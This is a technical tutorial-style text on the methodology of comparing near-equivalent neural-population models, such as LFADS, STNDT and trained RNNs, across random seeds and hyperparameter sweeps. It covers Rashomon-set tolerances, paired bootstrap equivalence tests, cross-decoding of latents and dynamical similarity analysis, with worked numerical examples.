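Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how much networks differ when only the seed changes, and what increases or reduces that difference. They trained 3,400 RNNs, with 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions, on four tasks: remembering binary inputs, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after the loss reached a threshold for the task, so networks in the same condition finished with similar losses, with standard deviations from about 1% to 18% of the mean.

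They measured differences at three levels. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts the next state from recent ones. If $A_x$ and $A_y$ are the rules for two networks, the distance between them is

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\, \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This has the same form as the change of coordinates $QFQ^{-1}$ in the previous section, but it only allows for rotations and reflections, so a stretch can still count as a difference. For weights, they compared the matrices of recurrent connections after reordering the neurons to match as well as possible. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in the pulse task) and took the standard deviation of the error across seeds.

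| Factor increased | Difference in dynamics | Difference in weights | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Regularisation | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of reusing the random features it started with. Networks that keep their random features change their weights less during training, but their dynamics differ more across seeds because each seed starts with different features.

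Making a network wider usually weakens feature learning, so when Huang and colleagues tested the effect of size, they scaled the initial weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant. With ordinary scaling, larger networks were still more alike on most tasks, but on the binary memory task, feature learning collapsed in the widest networks and their dynamics differed more.

They also measured how much of the distance between networks was noise, by splitting a single network's activity into two halves and computing the distance between the halves. This distance averaged about a tenth of the distance between networks, so the differences between seeds were real.

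A sweep may vary model size and regularisation, so it can contain some settings whose seeds nearly agree and others whose seeds don't. High agreement isn't enough reason to choose a setting, because strong regularisation could push every seed towards the same wrong answer.

### Coordinated dropout and automated searches

The history of LFADS is a useful test of whether a better search removes the problem, because its developers made two large improvements to how people tune it.

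The first dealt with the overfitting that Keshtkaran and Pandarinath found, in which an autoencoder passes spikes straight from input to output. Suppose a neuron with a true rate of 0.1 spikes per bin fires once in ten bins. The true rate scores $\log 0.1 - 10 \times 0.1 = -3.30$ under the Poisson formula given earlier. A network that copies its input predicts a rate of 1 in the bin with the spike and almost 0 elsewhere, so it gets a higher score of about $\log 1 - 1 = -1$ even though its rates are wrong.

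Validation on new trials doesn't expose the copying, because the encoder also receives the spikes from those trials. In a random search of 200 LFADS models on synthetic data, the models with the best validation likelihood were poor at recovering the true firing rates. Coordinated dropout removes the advantage of copying. When it hides an entry that contains a spike, a copying network predicts a rate near zero there, and the logarithm of that rate is so negative that the penalty is very large. The network does better by using other neurons and other times. With coordinated dropout, validation likelihood became a reliable guide to the quality of the rates.

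That solved a problem with the rates, but extraneous dynamics are a different problem. Models A and C in the previous section predict the same rates, so a score based on rates can't distinguish them, no matter how carefully the method hides the input.

Reliable validation made possible the second improvement in AutoLFADS, an automated search called population-based training. The search replaces weak models with altered copies of better ones. These copies inherit weights as well as hyperparameters, and the hyperparameters can change during training. On a subset of 184 trials from a maze-reaching recording, a single AutoLFADS model beat all 100 LFADS models with random hyperparameters, both at decoding hand velocity and at matching average firing rates.

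This is a good reason to prefer AutoLFADS to a random sweep for prediction, but for interpretation, converging on one setting mostly hides the ambiguity. The search ends with few settings to compare, so the analyst can no longer see how the latents depend on them. The effect of the seed also remains unknown, because the surviving models may all descend from one set of initial weights, and their latents could agree for that reason and not because the data require it. Better regularisation may bring independent runs closer together, as it did for Huang and colleagues, but confirming this requires independent runs.

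An analyst who uses AutoLFADS should therefore repeat the whole search with several seeds and compare the latents of the winning models. Pei and colleagues used three seeds, but only to measure the spread in the score.

### Crossing settings with seeds

In a crossed design, the researcher draws fewer settings and trains each of them with several seeds. A budget of 200 runs could cover 40 settings with 5 seeds each. Bergstra and Bengio instead drew the seed at random from three values along with the other hyperparameters, which is fine for finding a good score but mixes the effect of the seed with the effects of the other hyperparameters.

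The table compares four ways to use 200 runs. The second and third columns give the approximate standard error of each variance, as a percentage of that variance, assuming the variation is normal and equally large at every setting. The last two columns use a formula from Bergstra and Bengio. If a fraction $v$ of the search space is good, the chance that at least one of $S$ random settings falls in it is $1 - (1 - v)^S$.

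| Settings × seeds | Error in variance between seeds | Error in variance of setting averages | Chance of a setting in the best 1% | Chance of a setting in the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | No estimate | No estimate without seed noise | 87% | Over 99% |
| 100 × 2 | 14% | 14% | 63% | 99% |
| 40 × 5 | 11% | 23% | 33% | 87% |
| 10 × 20 | 10% | 47% | 10% | 40% |

Solutions can fall into distinct types, as they did for Turner and colleagues, so a setting may need more than the two seeds that would be enough if latents varied smoothly. If a setting leads to one mechanism in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two seeds will produce both mechanisms only 42% of the time, while five will do so 83% of the time.

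The main drawback is a smaller chance of finding a very good setting. A first sweep with one run per setting helps by showing which ranges give high scores. The researcher can then draw 40 settings from those ranges and train each with five new seeds. The researcher should leave the first runs out of the comparison of latents, because some scored well only through a lucky seed.

Every run should use the same splits between training and test data and between held-in and held-out neurons. Otherwise differences in the data will look like differences between seeds. Models of different sizes can't share initial weights, so seed 1 at one setting is unrelated to seed 1 at another, and the five seeds are five repeats within a setting.

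The log should include every run, even those that failed, since failures show where a range of settings stops working. For each run, it should record the hyperparameters, the seed, the code version, the step at which training stopped, the training loss, the benchmark score, the saved weights, and the latents on one fixed set of trials. It is also useful to save weights at several points during training, because some networks change their mechanism while the score stays flat.

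The next step is to choose a quantity that describes the latents and doesn't depend on their coordinates, such as the frequency at which they rotate. Suppose three settings with three seeds each give these frequencies, in hertz:

| Setting | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average squared difference between two models with the same setting, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ the average for two models with different settings. Two models with the same setting differ only because of their seeds, while the others differ for both reasons. On average, therefore,

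$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = 2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{setting}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}\right)$$

Here the nine same-setting pairs give $D_{\text{same}} = 0.113$, and the 27 other pairs give $D_{\text{diff}} = 0.256$. The seed variance is 0.057 and the setting variance is 0.071, so seeds account for 44% of the variation and settings for 56%. Three settings are far too few for a reliable estimate. A full design of 40 settings and 5 seeds has 400 same-setting pairs and 19,500 others, but the pairs overlap, so they are not independent.

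The same ratio, $D_{\text{same}}/D_{\text{diff}}$, can be computed from squared distances between whole sets of latents, but it is then only approximate, because measures such as the one Huang and colleagues used realign each pair of networks separately. Their check for noise, which compares two halves of the trials from one model, is also worth copying. If the halves differ about as much as two seeds do, the apparent effect of the seed may be measurement error.

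If most of the variation comes from seeds, no choice of hyperparameters will settle which latents to interpret, and the analyst has to look for features that all the seeds share. If most of it comes from settings, restricting the settings would make the models agree, but the analyst needs a reason other than the score to prefer one range. The calculation should include only models whose scores tie. This will remove a few seeds from some settings, but the averages over pairs still work.

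A single percentage can also hide differences between settings. In the example, the seed variance is 0.09 at setting C and 0.04 at A and B. It helps to list the variance for each setting and, where solutions fall into types, the number of seeds of each type.

The log can also help identify which hyperparameters are responsible. Bergstra and Bengio fitted a Gaussian process to predict the score from the settings. The same method can predict the rotation frequency, or any other summary of the latents, although with 40 settings it will detect only the strongest effects. A hyperparameter that has a large effect on the latents but little effect on the score is a likely source of misleading ties. The researcher can then run a second, smaller sweep that varies only that hyperparameter, with several seeds at each value.

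## Deciding which models count as tied

The comparison of settings and seeds should include only models whose scores tie, but two trained models almost never have exactly the same score. The analyst therefore chooses a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and counts a model as near-equivalent to the best one if its score $Q_m$ is at most $\varepsilon$ lower:

$$\mathcal{S}(\varepsilon) = \{\, m : Q_m \ge Q_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon \,\}$$

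A tolerance of zero leaves only the top-ranked model, while a large tolerance includes models that predict the data worse. A good tolerance depends on how accurately you can measure the gap between two scores with the test trials, and on how large a gap matters.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. The name goes back to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) and comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. About 140,000 such equations are possible, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest, yet they imply that different variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

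Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed the idea formally in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They describe the problem as ambiguity about which of many well-fitting models to interpret.

*Can we Agree?* (2023) sets the tolerance as a fixed amount above the lowest loss, while *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) sets it as a proportion of the lowest risk. A fixed amount suits co-smoothing better. The score is a gain over a flat mean rate, and using a different baseline would add the same constant to every model's score. That would change the size of a 1% tolerance but not the gaps between models.

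### Three tolerances chosen by hand

Dabholkar and Barak used a different tolerance for each kind of model:

| Models | Tolerance | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models | 0.001 | The teacher's score |
| LFADS | 0.005 | The best LFADS model's score |
| STNDT | 0.013 | The best STNDT model's score |

They chose these values by hand and give no derivation. The reference point also matters, because the best score in a sweep may be high partly by luck, whereas the teacher's score doesn't depend on the sweep. The two architectures also needed separate reference points. The two STNDT models they show as examples score about 0.349, at least 0.015 below the best LFADS model, so neither would have tied with it under any of the three tolerances.

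In a further analysis, Dabholkar and Barak pooled the architectures and kept every model that scored between 0.348 and 0.36, which gave 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT models. (Two of their captions put the lower limit at 0.345.) Their best LFADS model scored at least 0.3647, so the main analysis, with its tolerance of 0.005, kept only LFADS models above about 0.3597. The two analyses therefore used almost entirely different LFADS models but led to the same conclusions about the latents. This is decent evidence that the conclusions don't depend on the exact tolerance, but it doesn't show what tolerance to use for another recording.

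### Measuring a gap with a paired bootstrap

A model's score would change if the monkey had made a different set of test reaches. The bootstrap estimates how much by drawing new sets of trials from the existing ones. Pei and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the test trials and compared pairs of models by their co-smoothing scores on each sample. In most comparisons, the same model scored higher in nearly all the samples, so they concluded that the rankings did not depend on the particular test trials. But their baseline methods' scores ranged from 0.187 to 0.346 on the maze data, and the gaps within a sweep are much smaller.

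For two models from a sweep, the procedure is:

1. For each model and test trial, save the log-likelihood gain over the mean rate, in bits. Also save the number of held-out spikes in the trial.
2. Draw 574 trials at random from the 574 test trials, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Score both models on these same trials, by adding up each model's gains and dividing by the total number of spikes.
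4. Record the difference between the two scores.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences give a 90% interval for the gap. (A hundred repeats would leave only about five values beyond each end.)

Here is an example with four trials:

| Trial | Spikes | First model's gain (bits) | Second model's gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
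| 3 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The two models score 0.360 and 0.350, a gap of 0.010. Suppose a bootstrap sample contains trial 2 once and trial 3 three times. The first model then scores $15.0/60 = 0.250$ and the second $15.8/60 = 0.263$. The first model's score drops by 0.11, but the gap changes by only 0.023, because the two models find the same trials hard.

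This is why the comparison has to be paired. If the choice of trials gives each score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors in the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then the standard deviation of the gap is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For instance, with $\sigma = 0.004$ and $\rho = 0.95$, this is 0.0013. Drawing separate trials for each model would remove the correlation and give 0.0057, which is too large to distinguish models whose scores differ by 0.005.

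The bootstrap should resample whole trials rather than single time bins, since the bins within a trial are not independent. Its interval accounts only for the choice of trials, so the ranking could still change with different held-out neurons. It also leaves out the variation between seeds, which is a real difference between models and not an error in measuring any one of them.

### Equivalence needs a margin

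If two models count as tied whenever the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero, almost any two will tie on a small or noisy test set. Breiman made a similar complaint about yes-or-no tests of fit, which have so little power on data with many dimensions that they accept many models.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold such as 1%. They trained 1,000 medical image classifiers, with a group of 50 random initialisations for each combination of five datasets and four architectures. For each group, they calculated how far a model's accuracy had to fall below the best model's before they could reject the hypothesis that the two had the same true error rate. All but two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group.

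The result is good evidence against trusting the top-ranked model. Models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, and the model Lockfisch and colleagues had used to tune the hyperparameters did not stand out. The result is much weaker evidence that the models were equally good. In one group, models that the statistical test could not tell apart differed in accuracy by up to 16%. The calculation also used only each model's overall accuracy, so it lost the advantage of testing every model on the same images.

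An equivalence margin reverses the burden of proof. The analyst decides in advance how large a loss of score is too small to matter, and uses that value as $\varepsilon$. A model then counts as near-equivalent only if the whole interval for its gap to the best model lies below $\varepsilon$. With the 90% interval above, this is a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows four invented cases with a margin of 0.005:

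| Gap to the best model | 90% interval | Significantly worse? | Near-equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | No | Yes |
| 0.003 | 0.002 to 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.004 | −0.004 to 0.012 | No | Undecided |
| 0.009 | 0.007 to 0.011 | Yes | No |

The model with a gap of 0.003 is measurably worse, but not by enough to matter. The model with a gap of 0.004 would pass a test for "no significant difference", though it could be 0.012 worse. More test trials would show whether it is close enough to count as tied. Under the weaker rule, which counts models as tied if they don't differ significantly, more trials would only shrink the tied set.

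The rule is stricter than comparing the observed gap with the margin $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.0013, a model has to come within about 0.003 of the best to qualify. If the noise is much larger, no model will qualify, and the analyst has to collect more test trials or accept a wider margin.

Choosing the margin $\varepsilon$ still takes judgement. *Model Selection and Averaging* mentions setting it to an increase in risk that is acceptable in practice. Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a difference between two algorithms is unlikely to matter in practice, even if it is statistically significant, when it is smaller than the variation due to the random sampling of the data. An analyst could retrain a few settings on different random splits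 of the trials, measure how much their scores vary, and set $\varepsilon$ to about that size.

### The best of 200 noisy scores

Any procedure that picks the highest of many scores selects partly for luck. Cawley and Talbot call this overfitting in model selection, because it fits the hyperparameters, rather than the weights, to the peculiarities of a finite sample.

They demonstrated it on an artificial classification problem with a known distribution, so that they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters on each one by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

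Searching over more hyperparameters makes overfitting easier. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale for all its inputs to a version with a separate scale for each input. The more flexible version usually did better on the selection criterion but worse on test data. On a heart-disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version. The chosen settings were closer to the true optimum with 256 validation points than with 64. Genkin and Engel found a related problem in models of neural dynamics, where the model that validates best can change with the data.

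Suppose a random sweep yields 200 equally good models, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the top score will be about $2.75\sigma$ above the models' true value. The median is slightly lower. The chance that all 200 scores fall below a level $x$ standard deviations above the true value is $\Phi(x)^{200}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance for a single score. This equals one half when $\Phi(x) = 0.9965$, or $x = 2.70$.

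With $\sigma = 0.004$, the top-scoring model would look about 0.011 better than it is. Keeping only the models within 0.005 of that inflated score would leave about 16 of the 200 on average, even though all 200 are equally good.

But the noise is mostly not independent, because every model faces the same trials. An unusually easy set of trials raises all the scores together and gives the winner no advantage. Only the part of the noise specific to each model matters, so the expected lead shrinks to

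$$2.75\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the lead falls from 0.011 to about 0.0025, and the same tolerance keeps nearly all 200 models. The correlation therefore matters as much as the noise in a single score. Estimating it takes very little computation because every model in the sweep already has a saved log-likelihood for each trial.

Some of the winner's luck remains, and an ordinary paired bootstrap doesn't remove it because the bootstrap treats the choice of winner as fixed. One remedy is to pick the best model on half the test trials and measure the gaps on the other half, which makes the scores about 1.4 times noisier. With enough data, picking the winner on a separate set of trials avoids this extra noise. The benchmark's private test set once provided a separate check on a final choice. Dabholkar and Barak's 1,721 training and 574 test trials add up to the 2,295 trials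 that the benchmark releases for training, so their scores don't use the private set.

### A tie on one score only

Models can tie on one measure and differ on another. For instance, Pei and colleagues found random LFADS and NDT models that reached the ceiling on behavioural decoding but had very different co-smoothing scores. An analyst who defined ties by behavioural decoding would have counted all of these models as tied.

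Two measures can move in opposite directions. When Pei and colleagues smoothed the rates from AutoLFADS over time, behavioural decoding improved but co-smoothing got worse. In the interval-timing recording, some models with very poor co-smoothing matched each neuron's average response better than good models did. The measure of this match originally compared each trial's prediction with the average for its condition, so models that correctly captured differences between trials scored worse. The team changed it to average the model's predictions before making the comparison.

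An analyst can require a tie on several measures, such as co-smoothing and forward prediction (predicting activity just after the end of the trial). Each measure then needs its own tolerance. On the maze data, NDT's standard error over three seeds was 0.005 for co-smoothing but 0.010 for forward prediction. Adding measures can rule out models that predict badly in some respect, but not models whose extraneous dynamics leave every prediction unchanged.

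### When the tolerance is too wide or too narrow

A wide tolerance undermines the comparison of latents. Dabholkar and Barak compare models on the premise that all of them contain the true latents, so anything one model has that the others lack is probably extraneous. If the set includes weak models that missed part of the true dynamics, a model that captured that part will wrongly appear to have extraneous latents.

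The weak models may also outnumber the good ones. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for a small enough tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a growing dataset, the average model in a Rashomon set of classifiers performs almost as badly as the tolerance allows. The number of models grows so fast with $\varepsilon$ that most of them score near the lowest level allowed. A random sweep need not follow this pattern, but a histogram of its scores will show whether it does.

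A narrow tolerance makes the choice of models depend more on noise and may leave too few to compare. Larger hidden Markov students tended to score higher, so a very small $\varepsilon$ would also tend to drop simpler ones that had the right dynamics. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in forecasting. An intermediate tolerance worked best there, because too small a value discarded genuinely different models and too large a value admitted noise.

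The forecasting study could tune its tolerance because it had an outcome to measure. A real recording provides no known latents to tune against, and an analyst who adjusts $\varepsilon$ after seeing the models' latents can make the models appear to agree. It is safer to fix $\varepsilon$ beforehand, then repeat the comparison at half and twice that value, noting how many models and settings remain each time.

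## Comparing the latents of near-equivalent models

The analyst now wants to know whether the latents of the near-equivalent models differ, and which models contain structure that the others lack. Real recordings have no known teacher to compare the models against, so Dabholkar and Barak compared them with one another using cross-decoding, which predicts each model's latents from those of each of the others.

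### Cross-decoding step by step

1. Run every model's encoder on the same test trials and save the latents in every time bin.
2. For each ordered pair of models, $u$ and $v$, fit a linear regression that predicts $v$'s latents from $u$'s latents in the same bin: $\hat z_v = Wz_u + b$.
3. Record the error $\mathcal{D}_{u \to v} = 1 - R^2$. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than the mean.
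4. Put the errors in a square table, with a row for each source model and a column for each target.
5. Average each column, leaving out the diagonal, where a model predicts itself:

$$\bar{\mathcal{D}}_v = \frac{1}{U-1}\sum_{u \neq v}\mathcal{D}_{u \to v}$$

Here $U$ is the number of models. It is safer to fit each regression on half the trials and compute $R^2$ on the other half, because otherwise a source with many latent dimensions can fit noise in the target.

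The argument for the column mean depends on every high-scoring model containing the true latents, while extraneous features vary from model to model. A model with only the true latents would then have a column of zeros, because every other model would contain all of its latents. A model with many features that the others lack would have a high column mean.

The argument only works if the models are first filtered by score. A model that missed half of the true latents would also be easy to decode, so without the filter, selecting by column mean would favour models that omit true latents.

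### An example with three models

Suppose the true state has two independent components, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Model 1 has only these as latents. Model 2 has them plus $e$, and model 3 has them plus $f$ and $g$. The extra latents are unrelated to the true state and to each other.

A regression from model 1 to model 2 predicts $s_1$ and $s_2$ perfectly and $e$ not at all. The three $R^2$ values are 1, 1 and 0, which average to 0.67, so the error is 0.33. The other pairs work the same way:

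| Source | Target: model 1 | Target: model 2 | Target: model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | – | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Column mean | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The column means rank the models correctly. The row means give the opposite order (0.42, 0.25 and 0.17), because a model with more features is a better source. An analyst who mixed up rows and columns would therefore pick the worst model.

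### The sweep on the maze recording

Dabholkar and Barak trained 200 LFADS and 120 STNDT models on the maze recording, with spikes counted in 20-millisecond bins. They kept the models that scored close to the best of their architecture and cross-decoded them within each architecture. The column means of the cross-decoding matrix varied across models and did not correlate with co-smoothing.

For each architecture, they then plotted the latents of the models with the lowest and highest column means. The two LFADS models scored 0.3647 and 0.3643, and the two STNDT models 0.3488 and 0.3495. Both gaps are much smaller than the usual variation between seeds, even though the models in each pair have the most different column means in their set. If the scores are in the same order as the plots, the STNDT model that was easiest to decode scored slightly lower than the hardest.

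The plots show several test trials as lines along the two directions in which the latents vary most. Dabholkar and Barak describe the trajectories as somewhat smoother in the model with the higher few-shot score, which tends to go with a low column mean. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because two dimensions may leave out much of what a model does and nobody knows how smooth the true trajectories are.

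### Pooling two architectures

Models of one architecture may share properties that come from the architecture rather than the data, so Dabholkar and Barak also cross-decoded the mixed pool of 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT models described earlier. Errors were larger between architectures than within them, so LFADS and STNDT tend to learn different latents. But models that were hard to decode from others of their own architecture were mostly also hard to decode from models of the other one.

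This is the best evidence that the column mean measures something real on the maze data. If a model's high column mean only reflected a quirk of the other LFADS models, we wouldn't expect STNDT models to give a similar result. But both kinds of model were trained on the same neurons in the same time bins, so the comparison can't rule out errors common to both architectures.

Dabholkar and Barak warn that an unbalanced pool can favour the larger group. Suppose every error within an architecture is 0.1 and every error between architectures is 0.3. With 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT models, the column means are

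$$\text{LFADS: } \frac{74 \times 0.1 + 40 \times 0.3}{114} = 0.17, \qquad \text{STNDT: } \frac{39 \times 0.1 + 75 \times 0.3}{114} = 0.23$$

The LFADS models look better only because there are more of them. Averaging over each architecture separately and then averaging the two results gives 0.2 for both. A crossed sweep needs the same correction if some settings have more tied seeds than others.

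### Checking the column mean against a known teacher

Dabholkar and Barak tested the column mean on their hidden Markov students, for which they knew the right answer. They cross-decoded the students whose co-smoothing was close to the teacher's, without using the teacher, and again measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of $1 - R^2$. A student's column mean correlated strongly with the error in predicting its latents from the teacher's, which measures extraneous dynamics. It did not correlate with the error in predicting the teacher's latents from the student's.

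The column mean can therefore substitute for a comparison with the truth if its premise holds, which it did for these students but may not for models of a real recording.

The column mean tracked the truth more closely than the few-shot score did. Dabholkar and Barak still prefer the few-shot score for benchmarks, because cross-decoding requires a population of models and its result depends on which models make up that "jury". A random sweep has already produced the population, so the first objection matters less here. Cross-decoding their mixed pool of 115 models takes 13,110 regressions, but each is a quick linear fit.

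### What the column mean can miss

Cross-decoding can't detect an extraneous feature that every model has. If models 1 and 3 in the example also contained $e$, every model could decode it and model 2's column mean would fall to zero. Adding one model without $e$ to the pool would expose the feature, because $e$ couldn't be decoded from that model's latents. This is a good reason to include different architectures, sizes and kinds of regularisation. More seeds of the same setting help less if that setting produces the feature.

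The error also depends on how $R^2$ combines dimensions. The earlier model C has the same two circular coordinates as model A, plus an unused third coordinate with 90% of the variance. Pooling the variance of all three coordinates gives an error from A to C of 0.9. Computing $R^2$ for each coordinate and taking the unweighted average gives an error of 0.33. The scikit-learn function that Dabholkar and Barak name uses the unweighted average by default.

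Pooling lets a high-variance dimension dominate, but the plain average depends on the target's coordinates, so a harmless rotation can change it. Suppose a target has one coordinate with variance 1 that the source predicts perfectly, and another with variance 9 that it can't predict. The plain average gives an error of 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the two and the source explains only 10% of its variance, so the error rises to 0.9.

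One remedy is to whiten the target first, rotating and rescaling its latents so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The error is then 0.5 in any linear coordinates. Whitening also magnifies tiny, noisy dimensions, so the analyst should drop those with a negligible share of the variance before whitening. If whitened and pooled errors rank the models differently, the difference probably comes from dimensions with unusually high or low variance, which are worth examining directly.

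Linear regression also treats a nonlinear recoding as a difference. If one model stores $x$ and another stores $x^3$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error is 0.16 in both directions although the two contain the same information. This matters less for the latents Dabholkar and Barak chose, because in both of their architectures a linear readout converts them into the logarithm of each neuron's firing rate. If two models predict the same rates for all neurons, any part of the latents that affects the rates must be a linear function of the log rates, and so of the other model's latents. Nonlinear recodings can then occur only in directions that don't affect the readout.

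This protection depends on the layer. The LFADS generator has more dimensions than the factors that the readout uses, so it has more room for activity that doesn't affect the rates. In STNDT, nonlinear steps separate the earlier layers from the readout. An analyst who plans to interpret one of these layers should cross-decode that layer, because a model whose final layer is free of extraneous activity could still have some in earlier layers.

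To check for recodings, the analyst can repeat the regressions with a small neural network instead of the linear map, again testing on separate trials. If the error drops a lot, much of the apparent surplus was the same information in another form. But a very flexible decoder can also mislead, because all the models receive the same spikes. If a source retains enough detail about those spikes, a powerful decoder could reconstruct another model's extraneous features from scratch.

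### Why symmetric measures can't identify the surplus

Most measures for comparing networks give one number for a pair of models, whichever comes first. Canonical correlation analysis finds directions in the two sets of latents whose activity is as correlated as possible. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it for their geometric comparison of recurrent networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which moments look alike in one model with which look alike in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' latents, with a row for each moment and the mean of each column subtracted, its linear version is

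$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

For models A and C, canonical correlation analysis finds two pairs of directions, each with a correlation of 1, so the models look identical. C's unused coordinate has so much variance that CKA is only 0.08, which makes the models look almost unrelated. Both measures are symmetric, so swapping A and C gives the same results. Even if a symmetric measure detects the difference, it can't show whether A lacks something or C has something extra.

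Averaging a symmetric distance over many models can help identify a model with few features of its own, since such a model will tend to be close to the others. But each distance combines the features that only this model has with those that only the other model has. Cross-decoding measures the two separately by using a different regression for each direction.

### Comparing the rules of motion

Regression and CKA both compare states, but two models can pass through similar states under different rules, or follow the same rule in spaces with different shapes. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the rules. It works in three steps:

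1. Combine each state with a number of earlier states into one long vector. A nonlinear system often follows a nearly linear rule in this larger space.
2. Reduce the vectors to $r$ dimensions and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next vector from the current one.
3. Find the rotation or reflection that brings the two models' matrices closest together, and record the remaining distance. This is the distance $d(A_x, A_y)$ from the earlier study of how much networks differ when only the seed changes.

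The DSA distance between models A and B, whose states go round the same circle in different coordinates, is zero. Model C follows the same circle but has an extra coordinate that changes sign in every bin. A can be compared with C by padding A's matrix with a third coordinate that it always maps to zero. The distance is then 1, whether A is compared with C or C with A. Because DSA is a mathematical metric and therefore symmetric, it can show that A and C differ but not which one has the extra coordinate.

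Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks trained to remember three binary inputs, with different architectures, activation functions, learning rates and seeds. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of trajectories to fit another, grouped the networks by architecture. DSA put nearly all of them close together, which matches the known result that they solve the task with the same arrangement of fixed points. Another test compared three kinds of decision-making network that had different dynamics, using inputs chosen to make their average trajectories look the same. Procrustes analysis could not separate the three kinds, but a simple classifier using the DSA distances almost always identified them correctly.

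An independent test also favoured DSA but exposed some weaknesses. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Uniquely Captures How Computations Develop in RNNs*, added different noise to two copies of the same chaotic trajectory. As they reduced the noise, the DSA distance changed by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes analysis. They also trained networks on parts of a task before the whole task, and only DSA ranked the networks in the expected order. But when the underlying dynamics were identical, DSA was further from zero than the other measures, and differences in DSA explained only 12% of the variation in the accuracy gap between networks.

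A DSA distance therefore needs a baseline. One option is the noise check described earlier, which compares two halves of one model's trials. For a baseline at the other extreme, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) shuffles the time order of one set of trajectories and measures how much the distance increases.

The settings also have to suit the data. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 to 100 delays in their first two tests, but a maze trial has only 35 bins, so the analyst would need far fewer. Ten were enough for their ring-shaped networks. Comparing every pair of models can also take too long. At 30 seconds each, the low end of their reported range, the 6,555 pairs in a pool of 115 models would take about 55 hours.

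In a sweep, DSA is most useful for sorting tied models into groups with similar dynamics. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) did this for networks trained on the same task, using DSA distances to map their solutions. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) averages the distances over all pairs of seeds, which suits a comparison of architectures but would hide separate groups of seeds.

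### Newer versions of dynamical similarity analysis

The first improvement, *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), speeds up the comparison by choosing the number of dimensions $r$ automatically and using faster methods to find the best rotation. It was about 15 times faster on simulated ring-shaped networks, with similar results. At that speed, the 55-hour comparison would take about four hours. In the same paper, a quicker alternative that compares only the eigenvalues of the fitted rules did poorly at separating two systems with the same eigenvalues but different patterns of flow.

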